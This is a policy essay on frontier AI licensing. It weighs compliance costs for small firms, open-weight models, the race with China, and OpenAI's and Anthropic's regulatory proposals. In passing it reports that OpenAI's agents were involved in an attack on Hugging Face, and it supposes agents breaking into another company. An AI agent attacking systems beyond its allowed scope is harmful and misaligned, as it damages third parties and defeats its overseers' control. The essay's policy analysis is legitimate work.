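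Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps new models from the people who fix software. OpenAI's September policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier models before powerful hacking abilities spread. Early access for selected defenders, as in Senator Warner's bill, would reduce this harm.

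In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute treats Anthropic's voluntary decision about its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 as evidence that companies can manage such risks without a government mandate. He would rely on lawsuits and industry standards to address what companies fail to manage. He also doubts that an official can certify a model as safe when its developer cannot predict everything it will do.

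Lyons wrote in May, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI failed to act on early warnings, which makes it harder to rely on a developer's private knowledge, and a lawsuit would have come too late to stop the agents. Lyons's point about certification remains strong, but a review can be useful even if it only finds faults in a sandbox and doesn't certify that a model is safe.

### Who can afford a licence

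A licence favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose the tests, security work and paperwork cost $50 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion would spend less than 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%.

Guha and colleagues support this objection mainly with evidence from medicine. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and another that found new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. The drug figure includes research, failed products and the cost of capital, so approval accounts for only part of it. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that licensing improved the quality of service in some previously unregulated health professions.

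Large companies can gain even more by influencing the standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argues that well-funded laboratories already do everything OpenAI wants the law to require, while a smaller company would have to "build a department" to comply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's June blueprint, under which CAISI would develop missing test methods together with the companies it evaluates.

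Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but is suspicious of Anthropic because it was winning the race when it proposed slowing down. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that leading companies will write the rules and shut out new competitors. A company's motives are a good reason to examine its proposal closely, but they do not show whether the proposal would reduce risk.

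Supporters usually reply that the rules would apply to only a few rich developers. No public register lists every large training run, so any count is an estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably meet the FRONTIER Act's tests for very large developers, counting affiliated companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have enough money to qualify, but it is less clear whether they have trained their own models above 10^26 operations. The total is roughly five to eight American companies, so the supporters are right about this tier.

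It is weaker for a threshold of 10^25 with no financial test. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted models above that level from roughly a dozen developers, and the number has probably grown since. Anthropic's proposal falls in between. It would combine the 10^25 threshold with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would therefore cover a laboratory that spent billions on AI research without selling anything.

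Even if few companies need a licence, the requirement may still limit competition, because a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually cross the same threshold. Exempting newcomers would protect competition but could miss a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues make this criticism of a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would license only companies with many users. OpenAI, for example, was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

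For a newcomer, waiting for approval could cost far more than applying. A training run of 10^26 operations, using about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. If the company had to keep those chips idle during a 90-day review, it would pay almost as much again. Google could use its chips for other work during the review. A licensing body should therefore decide on the plan before an applicant has to start paying for chips, and should give small applicants the same deadline as large ones.

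### Open models

Open models raise a different competition problem, because many companies build on weights that someone else has published. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal in 2023. He argued that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't ensure that nobody will misuse it. In his view, a regulator that demanded such assurance would effectively forbid publication, and the few organisations with full access would become much more powerful than everyone else.

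Guha and colleagues add that outsiders find faults in open models, as they do in open software, so limiting access could leave some dangers undiscovered. This scrutiny is useful, but finding a dangerous ability after a model is published may be too late. Giving independent researchers controlled access would preserve some of the benefit, but small companies could not freely adapt the model.

Lehane says that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and that frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". A high threshold would exempt many of these models, including DeepSeek-V3, but it would also exempt an efficient open model with dangerous abilities. A company would still need the licensing body's permission to publish a frontier model's weights.

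### Whether China would take the lead

The argument about China assumes that licensing would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, that the delay would be long compared with the American lead, and that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that review would prevent.

The Trump administration gives great weight to America's lead in AI. According to the Hoover Institution, Trump withdrew a stronger draft of his June order because he did not want to hinder that lead. But the administration was divided, and Lyons reports that some officials had wanted a process like the FDA's after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do.

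Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023. If an American company made a new generation every six months and had to stop all work for 90 days after each one, each generation would take nine months. The company would lose four months of progress a year, enough to use up a lead of six to 12 months in one and a half to three years if Chinese progress did not slow.

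That is a serious drawback, but the calculation assumes that nothing useful happens during the review. A company could continue smaller experiments and safety work, and would lose little time if the review overlapped with preparations. Chinese progress might slow as well, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Theft of a model's weights would erase a lead at once, so a licence that required good security could help preserve it.

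Amodei would rely heavily on export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates his plan to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Tight controls would make the US lead over China last longer, so American companies could accept more delay without losing it. But in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That weakened the controls Amodei relies on. It also makes it harder for the administration to reject short reviews on the grounds that the lead is too valuable to risk.

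An agreement with China to limit training would remove the problem of foreign competition more directly. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither promised to limit training. A limit would also require better ways to detect secret training runs. Chinese companies already face official checks on public chatbots, but not on training.

A national licence would also place few limits on foreign developers. Congress could require a Chinese company to get a licence before selling a model to Americans, but could not control how the company trained it. Guha and colleagues warn that demand from American customers could encourage overseas suppliers to evade the rules, and published weights would be especially hard to keep out of the country.

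However, a lead over China does not make an American accident less dangerous. If OpenAI's agents break into another company, OpenAI's lead over a Chinese rival does not protect that company. Competition with China is therefore a better reason to keep reviews short than to have none, unless even a short review would end the American lead.

### What the developers ask for

Voluntary restraint has the same weakness inside the United States, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that does not. Amodei argues that if developers coordinated their pace, they could spend time on safety without giving up a commercial advantage. A binding rule could provide that coordination, which helps explain why companies now ask for regulation they once resisted.

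OpenAI's September statement calls for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" of a handful of laboratories. The proposal includes common tests, independent assessments, security rules, incident reports, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web lists "evaluation gates before deployment" among the requests, but OpenAI does not ask for a licence or propose that an official must approve deployment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also supports the compulsory outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act.

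Critics close to the White House say the companies want to protect their dominance, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI answers that democratic standards would reduce the power of companies that now set their own rules. Standards would do this if officials could make them stricter against the companies' wishes.

Anthropic has moved closer to licensing. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block or reverse releases, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. His September essay mainly called for outside evaluators inside each company and coordination between companies and governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

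The second essay by Anthropic's CEO, published on 30 November, went further than his first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that it appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress. Under its proposals, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally. Officials could stop training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of the safety standards for its level of capability.

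This is still not a licence, because a developer could apparently begin a training run without an official's consent. Amodei still describes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

One of his principles comes closer to prior approval. After a large increase in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. The responsible agency could extend the wait, but if it did nothing before the wait ended, the company could go ahead. American merger law similarly requires companies to notify the government of large deals and normally wait 30 days before completing them. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version of the principle, with an exception for safety and security research.
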